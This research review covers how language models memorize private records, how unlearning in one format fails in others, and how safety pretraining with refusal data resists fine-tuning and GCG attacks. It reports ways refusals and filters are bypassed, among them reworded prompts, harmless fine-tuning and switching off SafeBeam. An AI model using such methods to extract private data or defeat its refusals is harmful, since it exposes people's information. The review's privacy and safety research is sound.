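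Across all the methods, the prefix and question tests mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.84 for Qwen and 0.85 for gpt-oss. Among methods with a prefix perplexity below 100, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.05, so once a model can complete a record fairly well, its prefix score poorly predicts how readily it answers a question about the patient.

The question test gives the first letter of the medicine, so a model could score better just by having learned the invented names, without knowing which patient took which medicine. Asking the same question about a different patient would show how much of the score depends on linking the medicine to the patient.

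*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every exact reproduction of training text. Small changes to the style of a prompt were still enough to get memorized information past it.

### Personal details in requests and responses

In instruction-formatted data, a private detail can appear in the request or in the response. Conventional instruction tuning computes the loss only on the response, so details in the request affect the model only as context.

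This suggests that models should recall details from responses more easily, but Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, do not test it. They put the personal details in the responses because the loss covers only the responses. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies the opposite case, where the details appear only in the input and are irrelevant to the output. A proper comparison would put the same kinds of details in requests for some invented people and in responses for others, with the same model and the same number of copies.

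Furukawa and Oprea show that a fairly small set of conversations can teach a model private details. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented users, and then extended each conversation with a task that could call for personal information, such as drafting an email to a doctor. In the medical data, each user appeared in 2.7 conversations on average.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on the medical data. A detail counts as recalled if it is among the model's 50 highest-ranked candidates, a much looser standard than ranking it first. The prompt contained either the user's name alone or the part of the original response before the detail, with other personal details removed.

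| Detail | Name only, before | Name only, after | Original response, before | Original response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

The scores before fine-tuning measure how much the model could guess. Email addresses often resemble names, and the researchers had already excluded New York and Los Angeles because the model suggested them for almost everyone before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on these conversations roughly doubled the recall of email addresses from names, but dates of birth remained very hard to recover.

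Larger models learned more of the email addresses. When the prompt contained a summary of the user's symptoms, fine-tuning lowered the share of addresses in the top five by 0.6 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 4.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. Repetition had no consistent effect, perhaps because every detail appeared fewer than ten times.

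Furukawa and Oprea also tried removing identifiers. Their tool caught every email address but only 62% of locations, and it often mistook medicine doses for dates. The resulting model put placeholders in about a third of the medical replies that called for personal information. In the patient records, by contrast, the filter left a private fact that it was not designed to find.

Whether a private fact appears in the request or the response may matter less in pretraining, where the loss usually counts every token. If a forum post begins "I'm Tobias Renwick and I have type 2 diabetes", pretraining directly teaches the model to continue the first few words with his illness. But a stranger is more likely to ask a question than to type the start of that post, so a private fact may still be more exposed in the response of a FineInstructions pair, though these experiments don't test this.

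### Repetition and dilution in pretraining

Fine-tuning on a few thousand records is also a poor guide to how much a model retains from a large web corpus. Wei and colleagues therefore trained the Hubble models from scratch. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each comes in two versions, one trained on ordinary web text and one on the same text with planted material.

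The planted material included book passages, test questions and biographies. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times, and the copies together made up less than 0.1% of the training tokens. The invented biographies listed details such as a birthplace, university, email address and random identification code.

When the prompt supplied most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens recalled the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy after 16 copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token corpus, so a larger corpus dilutes a private record. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a record.

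Biographies planted once were barely detectable in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues applied four statistical tests for whether a biography had been in the training data, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect detection. The best score was 0.57 for biographies planted once and 0.90 for those planted 16 times. These scores set only a lower limit on memorization, since a better test might find more.

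The content of a record also affects how easily a model memorizes it. In a separate pretraining experiment, *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) found that models memorized canaries made of rare tokens more easily than canaries made of random tokens or model-written text. Increasing the copies of a rare-token canary from one to 16 doubled its measured privacy risk. Unusual names and code numbers may therefore be more exposed than ordinary phrases.

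Memorization also depended on when the planted text appeared in training. When all of it appeared in the first quarter, the final Hubble model had not memorized it. When all of it appeared in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout training.

These results suggest that rewriting has a drawback unrelated to format. Developers remove duplicate pages partly to reduce memorization, but a pipeline that makes several texts from one page can repeat a private fact after deduplication. If the developer uses the rewritten text late in training, the model also has less time to forget the fact.

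### Breaking up the wording while repeating the fact

Rewriting should therefore make a record harder to recite, because it breaks up the exact wording. But it can also state the private fact in more forms, which should make the fact easier to retrieve from a name.

Wei and colleagues tested both effects on the same biographies. They trained another pair of models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on data that replaced each planned copy of a biography with a different paraphrase. A program checked that every paraphrase still contained all the personal details. The researchers then compared these models with the ones trained on exact copies.

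In the easiest test, the prompt supplied the rest of the biography in its original wording, and the model chose the missing detail from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies reached 100% accuracy, while the one trained on paraphrases reached 89%. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the paraphrase-trained model did better than the exact-copy model on biographies that appeared many times in the training data.

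The evidence for stronger recall from names is limited because it comes only from the larger model. The smaller one could not generate the details after training on paraphrases. Zhao and colleagues also compared five different rewrites of each record with one rewrite repeated five times. Variety made no clear difference, though the repeated rewrite did slightly better on the privacy and usefulness measures as a whole.

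The layout of the records may explain this. GPT-5.5's paraphrase of Daugherty's record still began with her name and ended with the invented medicine, with dozens of conditions and other medicines in between. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, rewording alone also helped less than changing the order. A question-answer pair would leave out the intervening details, so it might do more to expose the link between the name and the medicine.

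Hubble's original biographies fit this explanation. Given only a name and nationality, the models were generally worse at recalling details from later in a biography. Email addresses were an exception, perhaps because they resemble names. Whether a model reproduced an identification code depended on the test prompt. It could complete the code when given the full preceding biography, but wrote a generic statement when given only the name.

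Wei and colleagues also planted examples from WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a sentence refers to. Some appeared as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions with answers. The more often the models had seen the multiple-choice examples, the worse they did when tested on those examples as sentences. The models may have learned which option was correct without learning how to complete the sentence. A sentence-completion test could therefore miss personal information that a model learned from questions and answers.

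This is only indirect evidence about private facts, because WinoGrande tests reasoning about short sentences. The biography experiment varied the wording but did not compare prose with question-answer pairs, and neither it nor the patient-record experiment added refusal training. Hubble's biographies would work well for testing the gating claim directly. One model would be trained on them as paraphrased prose and another as question-answer pairs, and both would then receive the same refusal training.

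## Unlearning in one format and testing in another

A model that refuses one question about a fact may still reveal the fact when asked differently. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) measured this by unlearning facts in one format and testing for them in several others.

The researchers chose 200 famous people, including the novelist Stephen King, because the models had already learned about them in pretraining. Their main results cover the first 100, with a separate unlearning run for each person. They started with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

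### Four ways to suppress a fact

Two of the four methods train the model on questions. Let $q$ be a question about King, $a$ the correct answer and $r$ a refusal such as "I don't know". Refusal tuning minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid q),$$

the same loss as ordinary safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training examples, yet were often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. Refusal tuning makes the answer less likely only by making the refusal more likely.

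Direct preference optimization (DPO) also pushes down the answer itself. It uses the same loss as ParaPO, with the refusal in place of the paraphrase and the model's original answer in place of the copy:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid q)}{p_0(r \mid q)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_0(a \mid q)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_0$ now gives the probabilities before unlearning.

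The other two methods train on prose passages about the person, without any questions. Gradient ascent reverses pretraining. For a passage $x$, it minimises

$$\log p_\theta(x),$$

so each step makes the passage less likely. This quantity has no lower limit, and a model that trains for too long can lose its ability to write sensible text.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces that risk. It keeps the half of DPO that pushes a response down and drops the half that needs a preferred one:

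$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss can't fall below zero, and it pushes the passage's probability down less strongly as the passage becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the push starts out as strong as in gradient ascent but is only about 18% as strong once the passage is a tenth as likely as it was at the start.

### The same facts in four kinds of test

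Ye and colleagues tested each model with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions whose answers had to be spelled out one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions covered the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the spelling questions covered the same facts as the direct questions. For each test, they recorded the probability of the correct answer before and after unlearning. The table shows how far that probability fell for Llama 3, as a percentage of its original value.

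| Method | Unlearning text | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | Questions | 58.12% | 34.03% | 5.67% | 19.23% |
| DPO | Questions | 48.89% | 27.32% | 4.45% | 11.63% |
| Gradient ascent | Prose | 42.47% | 48.95% | 20.03% | 14.62% |
| NPO | Prose | 46.81% | 53.37% | 19.63% | 17.33% |

Suppose the model originally gives King's birth year a probability of 0.80 in every test. Refusal tuning would lower this to 0.34 for a direct question, 0.53 for a blank and 0.75 for multiple choice. Gradient ascent would lower it to 0.46, 0.41 and 0.64 respectively. Even at the lowest of these probabilities, 0.34, a user who asks five times has about an 87% chance of seeing the right year at least once, if the model draws each reply independently.

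The two methods that trained on questions worked best on questions and lost most of their effect as the test format became less similar. The two that trained on prose did about equally well on questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts but much worse when the answer used different tokens. Ye and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent teaches the model not to write "1947" near King's name but doesn't stop it from choosing option B when B stands for 1947.

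Multiple choice exaggerates the difference somewhat. With four options, a model that knew nothing about King would give the correct letter a probability of about 25%. The average starting probability was 71.48%, so complete forgetting would lower it by only about 65% of its starting value. Refusal tuning produced about 9% of that possible decline and gradient ascent about 31%, still far less than their effects on the other formats. A multiple-choice question also lists the answer among its options, so a stranger could use one to confirm a suspicion that Tobias Renwick has diabetes but would have to think of diabetes first.

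Refusal tuning's high score on direct questions is also partly misleading. The same training lowered the probability of correct answers about other subjects, which the model was supposed to remember, by 48.11%, compared with 8.43% for gradient ascent. Refusal tuning apparently made the model reluctant to answer questions in general, and only a small part of the effect was specific to the chosen person.

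The Mistral results vary more but show the same weakness. Refusal tuning lowered the answer's probability by 33.13% on questions and 11.41% on multiple choice, while gradient ascent lowered it by 42.50% and 3.04%.

### Whether the format or the loss is responsible

Each method in this study used only one type of unlearning text. The difference between refusal tuning and gradient ascent could therefore come from the loss, the format of the text, or both.

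Two other studies changed the format while keeping the method the same. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) found that plain text gave the best balance of results across methods, but one gradient-based method did best when the unlearning text and the test were both multiple choice and the loss covered only the answer. *DUET* (2026) tested whether models would continue passages about Harry Potter. Its unlearning method worked best on this test when the question-answer training items were rewritten as statements. Matching the unlearning text to the test therefore seems to help.

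Unlearning does not always carry over to new wordings, even when the broad format stays the same. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. Forgetting was stronger on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. A developer who trains a model to refuse questions about a fact therefore covers some wordings and question types better than others.

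Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, likewise found that models trained to refuse geography questions could usually still recognise the right answer in another format, although a much smaller model did about as well across all the questions. The result also depends on the loss used for unlearning. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, report that a loss on the output tokens stopped a model from recalling harmful answers but not from recognising them in multiple-choice questions. Losses that altered the model's internal representations prevented both.

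### Redirecting one person's name to another

Ye and colleagues' own method, Rank-One Concept Redirection, also works on internal representations. It assumes that every request about King, however it is worded, has to make the model recognise King. The method alters that recognition so that the model treats King as someone else, who is Donald Trump in most of the experiments.

Earlier research suggests that a model gathers information about a person at the last token of their name, in its early layers. The method runs five sentences that mention King through the model and averages the activity at that token, just before it reaches one of the layer's weight matrices, $W$. Call this average $k$. It also calculates $R$, the difference between the model's average internal state for Trump and for King. It then adds a correction to $W$, which simplifies to

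$$\Delta = \frac{R\,k^\top P}{1+k^\top P k}.$$

The matrix $P$ removes directions that are important for other text. The researchers estimated these directions from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. When the input is $k$, the correction moves the layer's output from King towards Trump. When an input has little in common with $k$ outside the directions that $P$ removes, the output hardly changes. The researchers applied the correction to three early layers. It requires no training and took 21 seconds per person, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

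The edited Llama 3 model said that King's first published novel was *The Art of the Deal* and that his family had settled in Queens. Answer probabilities fell by 71.47% on questions, 59.62% on blanks, 24.50% on multiple choice and 28.72% on spelled-out answers, the largest reductions for Llama 3 in all four tests. Knowledge about other subjects fell by at most 7.82%, so the method was much more selective than refusal tuning.

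The method only partly closes the gap between formats. On multiple choice, a starting probability of 0.80 would fall only to 0.60. On Mistral, NPO reduced answers to fill-in-the-blank questions more than the method did (55.17% against 44.89%), but it also damaged other knowledge much more.

Redirection also makes the model give false information about a real person. If a developer redirected Renwick's name to another patient, the model might attribute that patient's illness to him. A famous target would reduce this risk and might work better, because more popular people made slightly more effective targets. Redirecting to random noise also worked, though somewhat less well.

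Another limitation is that the method depends on the name. Ye and colleagues print several attempts to trick the edited model, all of which include at least the surname King. A request that described King only by his books, or Renwick only by his symptoms, might not activate the altered recognition. Hazardous knowledge is even harder to target this way, because no single name covers everything involved in making a weapon. The researchers also assumed that an outsider could only send ordinary queries, so they did not test whether further fine-tuning would restore the original knowledge.

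### Two predictions about pretraining on questions

In any format, what remains after suppression depends on two quantities. If the answer has a probability $p$ before suppression and training removes a share $s$ of it, the remaining probability is

$$p(1-s).$$

The elicitation claim is about $p$, and the gating claim is mainly about $s$. Ye and colleagues' results support two opposite predictions about how pretraining on questions would affect $s$.

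On one view, pretraining on instruction-formatted data would make sensitive content easier to suppress, because refusal tuning works best on questions and a model that learned a fact from question-answer pairs may retrieve it mainly when asked a question.

An experiment on retrieval suggests how suppression might spread between formats. Jang and colleagues examined the internal state of their small models just before each answer. Two different requests for the same capital produced more similar states in the model trained on five forms of request than in the model trained only on statements. Replacing this state could make a failing request succeed or a successful one fail. If many requests produce a similar state, training that blocks the answer at that point might block it for all of them. This is an inference, because Jang and colleagues did not test unlearning.

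The opposing prediction is that training on a record in more formats gives the model more ways to reproduce it that unlearning doesn't cover. If a pipeline turns one record into a question, a summary and a table, refusal tuning on questions might have almost no effect on whether the model reproduces the record as a summary or a table.

Suppose pretraining on several formats raised the probability of the right multiple-choice answer from 0.60 to 0.80. If refusal tuning still reduced that probability by only 5.67%, it would fall to 0.75, compared with 0.57 without the extra formats. If the varied pretraining also helped suppression spread across formats, so that refusal tuning reduced the probability by 60%, it would fall to 0.32.

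Uniform formatting could also make suppression less precise. Sondej and Yang estimate that unlearning the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" affects the matching sentence about Spain and Madrid 84% as strongly, because the two facts share much of their internal representation. If thousands of patients appear in identically worded questions, a developer may find it hard to suppress the answer about Renwick without affecting answers about the other patients.

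Ye and colleagues' experiment does not show which of these predictions is right because it varied only the unlearning text and the test, not how the models first learned the facts. Llama 3 and Mistral were presumably trained on articles, interviews, quizzes and forum threads about King. Results for famous people, like those for bestselling books, are also a poor guide to how models reproduce private records.

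### Changing how a model learns facts before it unlearns them

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, come closest to the missing experiment. They taught models the same invented facts in different ways, then tried to make the models unlearn some of those facts. One data set contained 862 facts about 100 people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father," and the other contained 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned three existing models on the first and one on the second.

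In the main comparison, the researchers trained one version of each model on a single description of every fact and another on several paraphrases. They then applied either gradient ascent or the task vector method. For the task vector, they trained a copy of the model to overfit the text to be forgotten, then subtracted the resulting parameter changes from the original model.

Their main measure shows how selectively each method forgets. It compares how much of the target knowledge and how much of the other knowledge remains as unlearning becomes stronger, each as a share of its starting level. A score of 0.5 means both decline at the same rate, and higher scores mean the target knowledge declines faster. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on the family and biographical facts, tested with wordings the model had not seen.

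| How the model learned the facts | Gradient ascent | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Several paraphrased sentences per fact | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Paragraphs combining many facts | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Same paragraphs, but forgetting everything about a person | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Paragraphs of separate, self-contained sentences | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Wu and colleagues report that learning from paraphrases led to equal or better unlearning in 44 of 48 comparisons across all the models, unlearning methods and measures. When they tested with the original training sentences instead, the figure was 39 of 48. Many of the differences were small. On the question-answer data, for example, one of the two measures improved only from 0.50 to 0.51.

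This is evidence against the prediction that training on more wordings of a fact makes it harder to remove. Training on paraphrases also made the facts easier to elicit before unlearning, when the average probability of the correct answer in an unseen wording was 0.68, compared with 0.47 after training on single sentences. In this experiment, the facts that were easier to elicit were also suppressed more selectively.

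However, a model that suppresses a fact more selectively may retain more of it. If unlearning halved the target knowledge in both models, the paraphrase-trained model would still give the answer a probability of 0.34, compared with about 0.24 for the other. A second measure, which does not adjust for the starting levels, also favoured paraphrases. But both measures combine the target knowledge with the knowledge to be kept, so neither shows how likely a stranger is to obtain the fact after unlearning.

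When a paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, unlearning often removed both at about the same rate. Rewriting the paragraph as separate sentences raised the selectivity scores by 0.09 to 0.14 across the three models. A question-answer pair isolates a fact more clearly than a sentence in a paragraph does, so turning Renwick's record into such pairs might make it easier to suppress his diagnosis while keeping harmless information from the same page. This benefit would be smaller if the original record stayed in the training data.

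Wu and colleagues recommend separating facts in this way when a developer can identify in advance which ones are likely to need unlearning. They acknowledge that such a developer could also filter those facts out before training, but reply that people often ask for removal only after a model is in use.

One of the study's data sets is narrative and the other consists of questions, but they also differ in subject matter, training loss and which facts the model had to forget. The study therefore does not compare prose with questions for the same facts. A literature search found no experiment that teaches the same facts to one model as prose and to another as questions, then suppresses them in both.

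Two other studies vary what a model learns before unlearning, though not in that way. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a refusal and two wordings of an unsafe response, in six different orders. The researchers then used gradient ascent against one of the unsafe wordings. Whether the other wording also became less likely depended on the training order. Models trained on the same material in different orders can therefore respond differently to the same unlearning method.

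*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) provides some support for the idea of uncovered routes. The researchers trained an image-and-text model on multiple-choice questions with the options in several orders, but unlearned the questions only in their original order. On one set of science questions, the model still answered 25% of the apparently forgotten questions correctly in every other order tested, compared with 6% for a model retrained without those questions. On a second benchmark, the gap nearly disappeared (9% versus 7%). Reordering the options is also a much smaller change than switching between prose and questions.

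All of these experiments added the knowledge through fine-tuning, which may make it easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compared invented people added by fine-tuning with celebrities known from pretraining and found the fine-tuned knowledge more vulnerable to unlearning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which also concerns models for images and text, suggests that this is because fine-tuned facts are often isolated, while pretrained facts are more connected to a model's other knowledge. A rewriting pipeline adds its questions during pretraining, so paraphrasing may not have the same advantage there.

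### A hazardous-knowledge test and its unlearning texts

Researchers often measure the unlearning of hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. To avoid publishing truly dangerous information, Li and colleagues limited the questions to precursors, closely related knowledge and individual components of that information. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

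The usual procedure is to unlearn a published collection of documents and then check whether the model's WMDP score falls. The unlearning text is therefore prose while the test is multiple choice, and gradient ascent and NPO performed poorly with this combination in Ye and colleagues' experiments. One could easily attribute a small drop in the score to this difference in format.

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) found another possible reason: the documents may not contain the facts needed to answer the questions. They searched the documents for longer words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions.

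Even these figures overstate the match. Hu and colleagues examined the first five computer security questions with a matching word and found only one real connection. In one of the other four, the answer to a question about Windows passwords contained "special", and the matching document used "specially" in a passage about a graphics chip's memory. They estimate that the documents cover about 10% to 15% of the computer security questions, but five examples are too few for a reliable estimate. They did not inspect the biology matches in the same way.

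Hu and colleagues' unlearning method, which targets the most informative words in a document, lowered the computer security score by only about 3 to 5 percentage points. Methods that disrupt a model's internal representations lower it more, but they may do so by damaging the model's knowledge of the whole field, including facts that never appeared in the unlearning documents. A change in the WMDP score is therefore weak evidence about format unless researchers have checked that the unlearning text and the questions contain the same facts.

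Sondej and Yang avoided the mismatch by generating the unlearning text from the test questions. They selected 144 biology and 203 computer security questions and generated three simple sentences for each. The unlearning text therefore covers the facts in the test. However, this method works only for facts that someone has already listed, and an attacker could ask about others.

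## Rewriting harmful web text as lessons and refusals

Maini and colleagues rewrite harmful web pages before pretraining, whereas unlearning begins after a model has learned the sensitive content. They turn the milder pages into lessons and the worst into requests followed by refusals. The refusals use the instruction format in the opposite way to FineInstructions, because they withhold what the page contained.

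### From a safety score to a rewritten page

The pipeline first scores each page from 0 to 5. A page that scores 0 suits any audience. Scores of 1 to 3 cover problems such as mild profanity, medical advice without professional backing, and brief mentions of weapons. Scores of 4 and 5 cover clearly harmful text, including detailed references to crime, violent threats, and personal information disclosed without consent.

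A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a much smaller model trained for the task do the scoring together. Maini and colleagues wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible, so they accepted a combination that scores some harmless pages too high. Weaker scorers they tried made stranger mistakes, such as giving a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a score of 3 for "illegal activity".

For pages with scores of 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B writes a lesson for middle-school pupils. The pipeline picks one of seven styles at random, including a textbook chapter, a podcast, and a conversation between a parent and a child. The researchers instruct the model to keep all the core ideas, explain why they are sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. Early instructions produced bland summaries that left out important details, so they revised the instructions to preserve more.

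Pages with scores of 4 and 5 become dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request based on the page, and an assistant declines, explains why, and may suggest something else. A further step turns such dialogues into third-person articles that teach the ethical point. Maini and colleagues call these articles moral education.

Tobias Renwick's clinic record should score 5 on this scale and become a refusal, like the last row in the table of clinic texts. But the rewriting might not remove his diagnosis from the training data. The instructions call for a request "containing problematic elements from the original text", such as "Help me tell his employer that Tobias Renwick has diabetes". Pretraining trains the model on every token, so it could learn the diagnosis from the request while learning to refuse. If the classifiers mistakenly scored the record 3, the instructions for lessons would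 favour keeping the diagnosis as a core idea.

### Warning tags and safety-aware decoding

The researchers also trained a version of the model with a warning tag, a special token that they inserted at random into unsafe text, at about 5% of positions. Safe text never contained it. The model learns to predict the tag as it would any other token, so the tag's probability becomes a measure of how unsafe a text looks. If $u$ is the probability that the text so far comes from an unsafe page, a well-trained model should give the tag a probability of roughly

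$$p_\theta(\text{tag} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05\,u.$$

SafeBeam, the accompanying decoding method, uses this probability as the model generates text. Ordinary beam search builds several candidate replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones after each token. SafeBeam first discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest. For example, if four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.002 and 0.001, SafeBeam drops the first two, even when they are the most likely continuations. Because it compares candidates only with each other, it can't guarantee that any of them is safe.

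The tags go into the unsafe text itself, so the tagged model was apparently trained on harmful pages that the other versions were given only in rewritten form. Its safety also depends partly on running it with SafeBeam, which anyone with a copy of the parameters can switch off.

### Why every model looked safe at first

All versions of the model have 1.7 billion parameters and use the architecture of SmolLM2, a small open model. The training text came from educational web pages, a programming forum, mathematical text and synthetic textbooks. The model card for the released version, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists 600 billion training tokens. Even the "raw" text was cleaner than the open web, since the web pages had already passed a filter for educational value.

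After pretraining, every version received essentially the same instruction tuning, in which about 10% of the examples were refusals. The tagged version also received some tagged examples of harmful replies. The researchers then sent the models harmful requests from four standard benchmarks and used a judge model to identify harmful replies. Vague or very short replies did not count.

Before tuning, the base model trained on ordinary data completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Maini and colleagues report that rates were near zero for all versions after tuning. The tuning data paired refusals with harmful requests much like those in the benchmarks, so every model could learn to refuse them whatever its pretraining. With all the rates so low, the benchmarks can't show which models would still refuse after a little more training.

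To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with worked solutions. The data is harmless, but every request receives an answer, which may weaken a recently learned habit of refusing. The table shows the attack success rates after this fine-tuning. From the third row on, each version adds to the one above it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
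|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With milder harmful pages added as lessons | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and SafeBeam added | 8.4% |

Removing all the unsafe pages made the model less safe than training on raw text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The difference is only five points and could be due to chance, since pretraining runs of this size are too expensive to repeat many times. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% as the researchers added the three kinds of rewritten text is much harder to attribute to chance.

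The size of each step depends on the order in which the researchers added the data. They did not test refusal dialogues without the lessons, for example. The later versions also contain more safety-related text overall. The account of the starting point is slightly inconsistent. Maini and colleagues write that the mathematics training nearly quadrupled the standard model's attack success rate, which would mean its earlier rate was closer to 10% than to zero.

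They also found that, after the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 8% when the tags were introduced in pretraining and about 30% when they were introduced only in instruction tuning. Early exposure seems to make a large difference, though the model also sees far more text in pretraining from which to learn what the tag means.

Larger models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Google's Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

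### Separating the refusal from the dialogue

Adding the refusal dialogues lowered the attack success rate by 8.5 points. These dialogues differ from the original pages in both format and content, so the result does not show that the dialogue format was responsible. Adding the moral education texts, which present the ethical message of a refusal as ordinary prose, lowered the rate by another 5.1 points. Pretraining can therefore strengthen refusals without presenting them as an exchange between a user and an assistant. However, the model had already seen the dialogues, so it remains unclear how well the prose would work alone.

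*Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety tuning, also suggests that explaining the danger matters more than stating a refusal. It compares responses that contain a refusal statement, an explanation, or both. Models trained on explanations alone were about as safe as models trained on both, and they refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The study concerns post-training, so the same may not be true of refusals in pretraining.

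Maini and colleagues did not train a model on harmful pages rewritten as questions with compliant answers, which a pipeline like FineInstructions might produce from the same pages. This missing comparison is important for the gating claim. Their results show that instruction-formatted data can strengthen a gate when its responses are refusals, but not whether compliant answers would weaken one, or whether they would do so more than the same content in prose.

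The same pipeline could test this by training one model on the worst pages as prose and another on the same pages as question-answer pairs, then training both identically. Comparing two more models, one trained on refusal dialogues and the other on an equal amount of moral education, would show whether the dialogue format helps with refusals.

The four benchmarks cover a wide range of harmful requests and mainly measure whether a model is willing to help. They do not test whether it can reproduce the content of a particular page, so a low attack success rate is only weak evidence that a specific fact, such as Renwick's diagnosis, would be hard to obtain.

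### Introducing the safety data later

In Maini and colleagues' main experiments, the safety data is present from the start of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* uses the same architecture, safety data and training length to test other schedules. One model received the safety data from the beginning. Two others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, then received the safety data. A fourth trained only on safe pages throughout.

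With ordinary decoding, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models both before and after instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, starting at 20% gave the best result. The base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. With SafeBeam, however, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because this gave the model the most time to learn which text the warning tag goes with.

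The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of apparent nonsense that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% were more resistant than those at either extreme, but with ordinary decoding the schedule made no noticeable difference.

Models that started at the beginning also had internal states that better distinguished safe from harmful text: a simple classifier applied to the last layer separated the two more accurately than in models that started later. Yet they were not the safest with ordinary decoding, so a model can represent this difference clearly without refusing harmful requests more reliably.

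The schedule also changed how much safety data each model saw. The early-start model trained on the mixture with safety data for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% start for 480 billion, and the 60% start for 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge this but note that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. This is a good argument that quantity alone cannot explain the results, but it does not separate the effect of quantity from that of timing, because a larger amount could help while an early start hurts.

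A model can evidently benefit from refusals in pretraining even when they are introduced partway through. But even the run that introduced the new mixture latest used it for the final 40% of tokens, so the result is weak evidence about whether confining safety data to a short mid-training stage would work.

### Better recall or practice with questions

The timing study also tested the models on TriviaQA, the general knowledge test on which scores changed little when Patel and colleagues rewrote a large corpus as questions and answers. Accuracy was 12.7% with the earliest start, 10.0% with the 20% start, 5.8% with the 60% start, and 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages. The model with the most rewritten text answered about twice as many questions correctly as the safe-only model, and it was also safer before instruction tuning. On its face, this is evidence that facts can become easier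 to elicit from a model without its output becoming harder to restrict.

Maini and colleagues' own TriviaQA results make this less convincing. The table compares similar pretraining mixtures in the two studies.

| Pretraining data | Original study | Timing study |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 35.2% | – |
| Only safe pages | 34.6% | 6.0% |
| Lessons, refusals and moral education from the start | 33.3% | 12.7% |

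In the original study, the safe-only model scored slightly higher than the model trained with rewritten text. The timing study gave the models no solved examples before each question. The much higher scores in the original study suggest an easier setup, probably with a prompt that showed the model how to answer. The two models may have stored about the same number of facts, but the refusals and conversational lessons may have given the model trained with rewritten text more practice at responding to questions.

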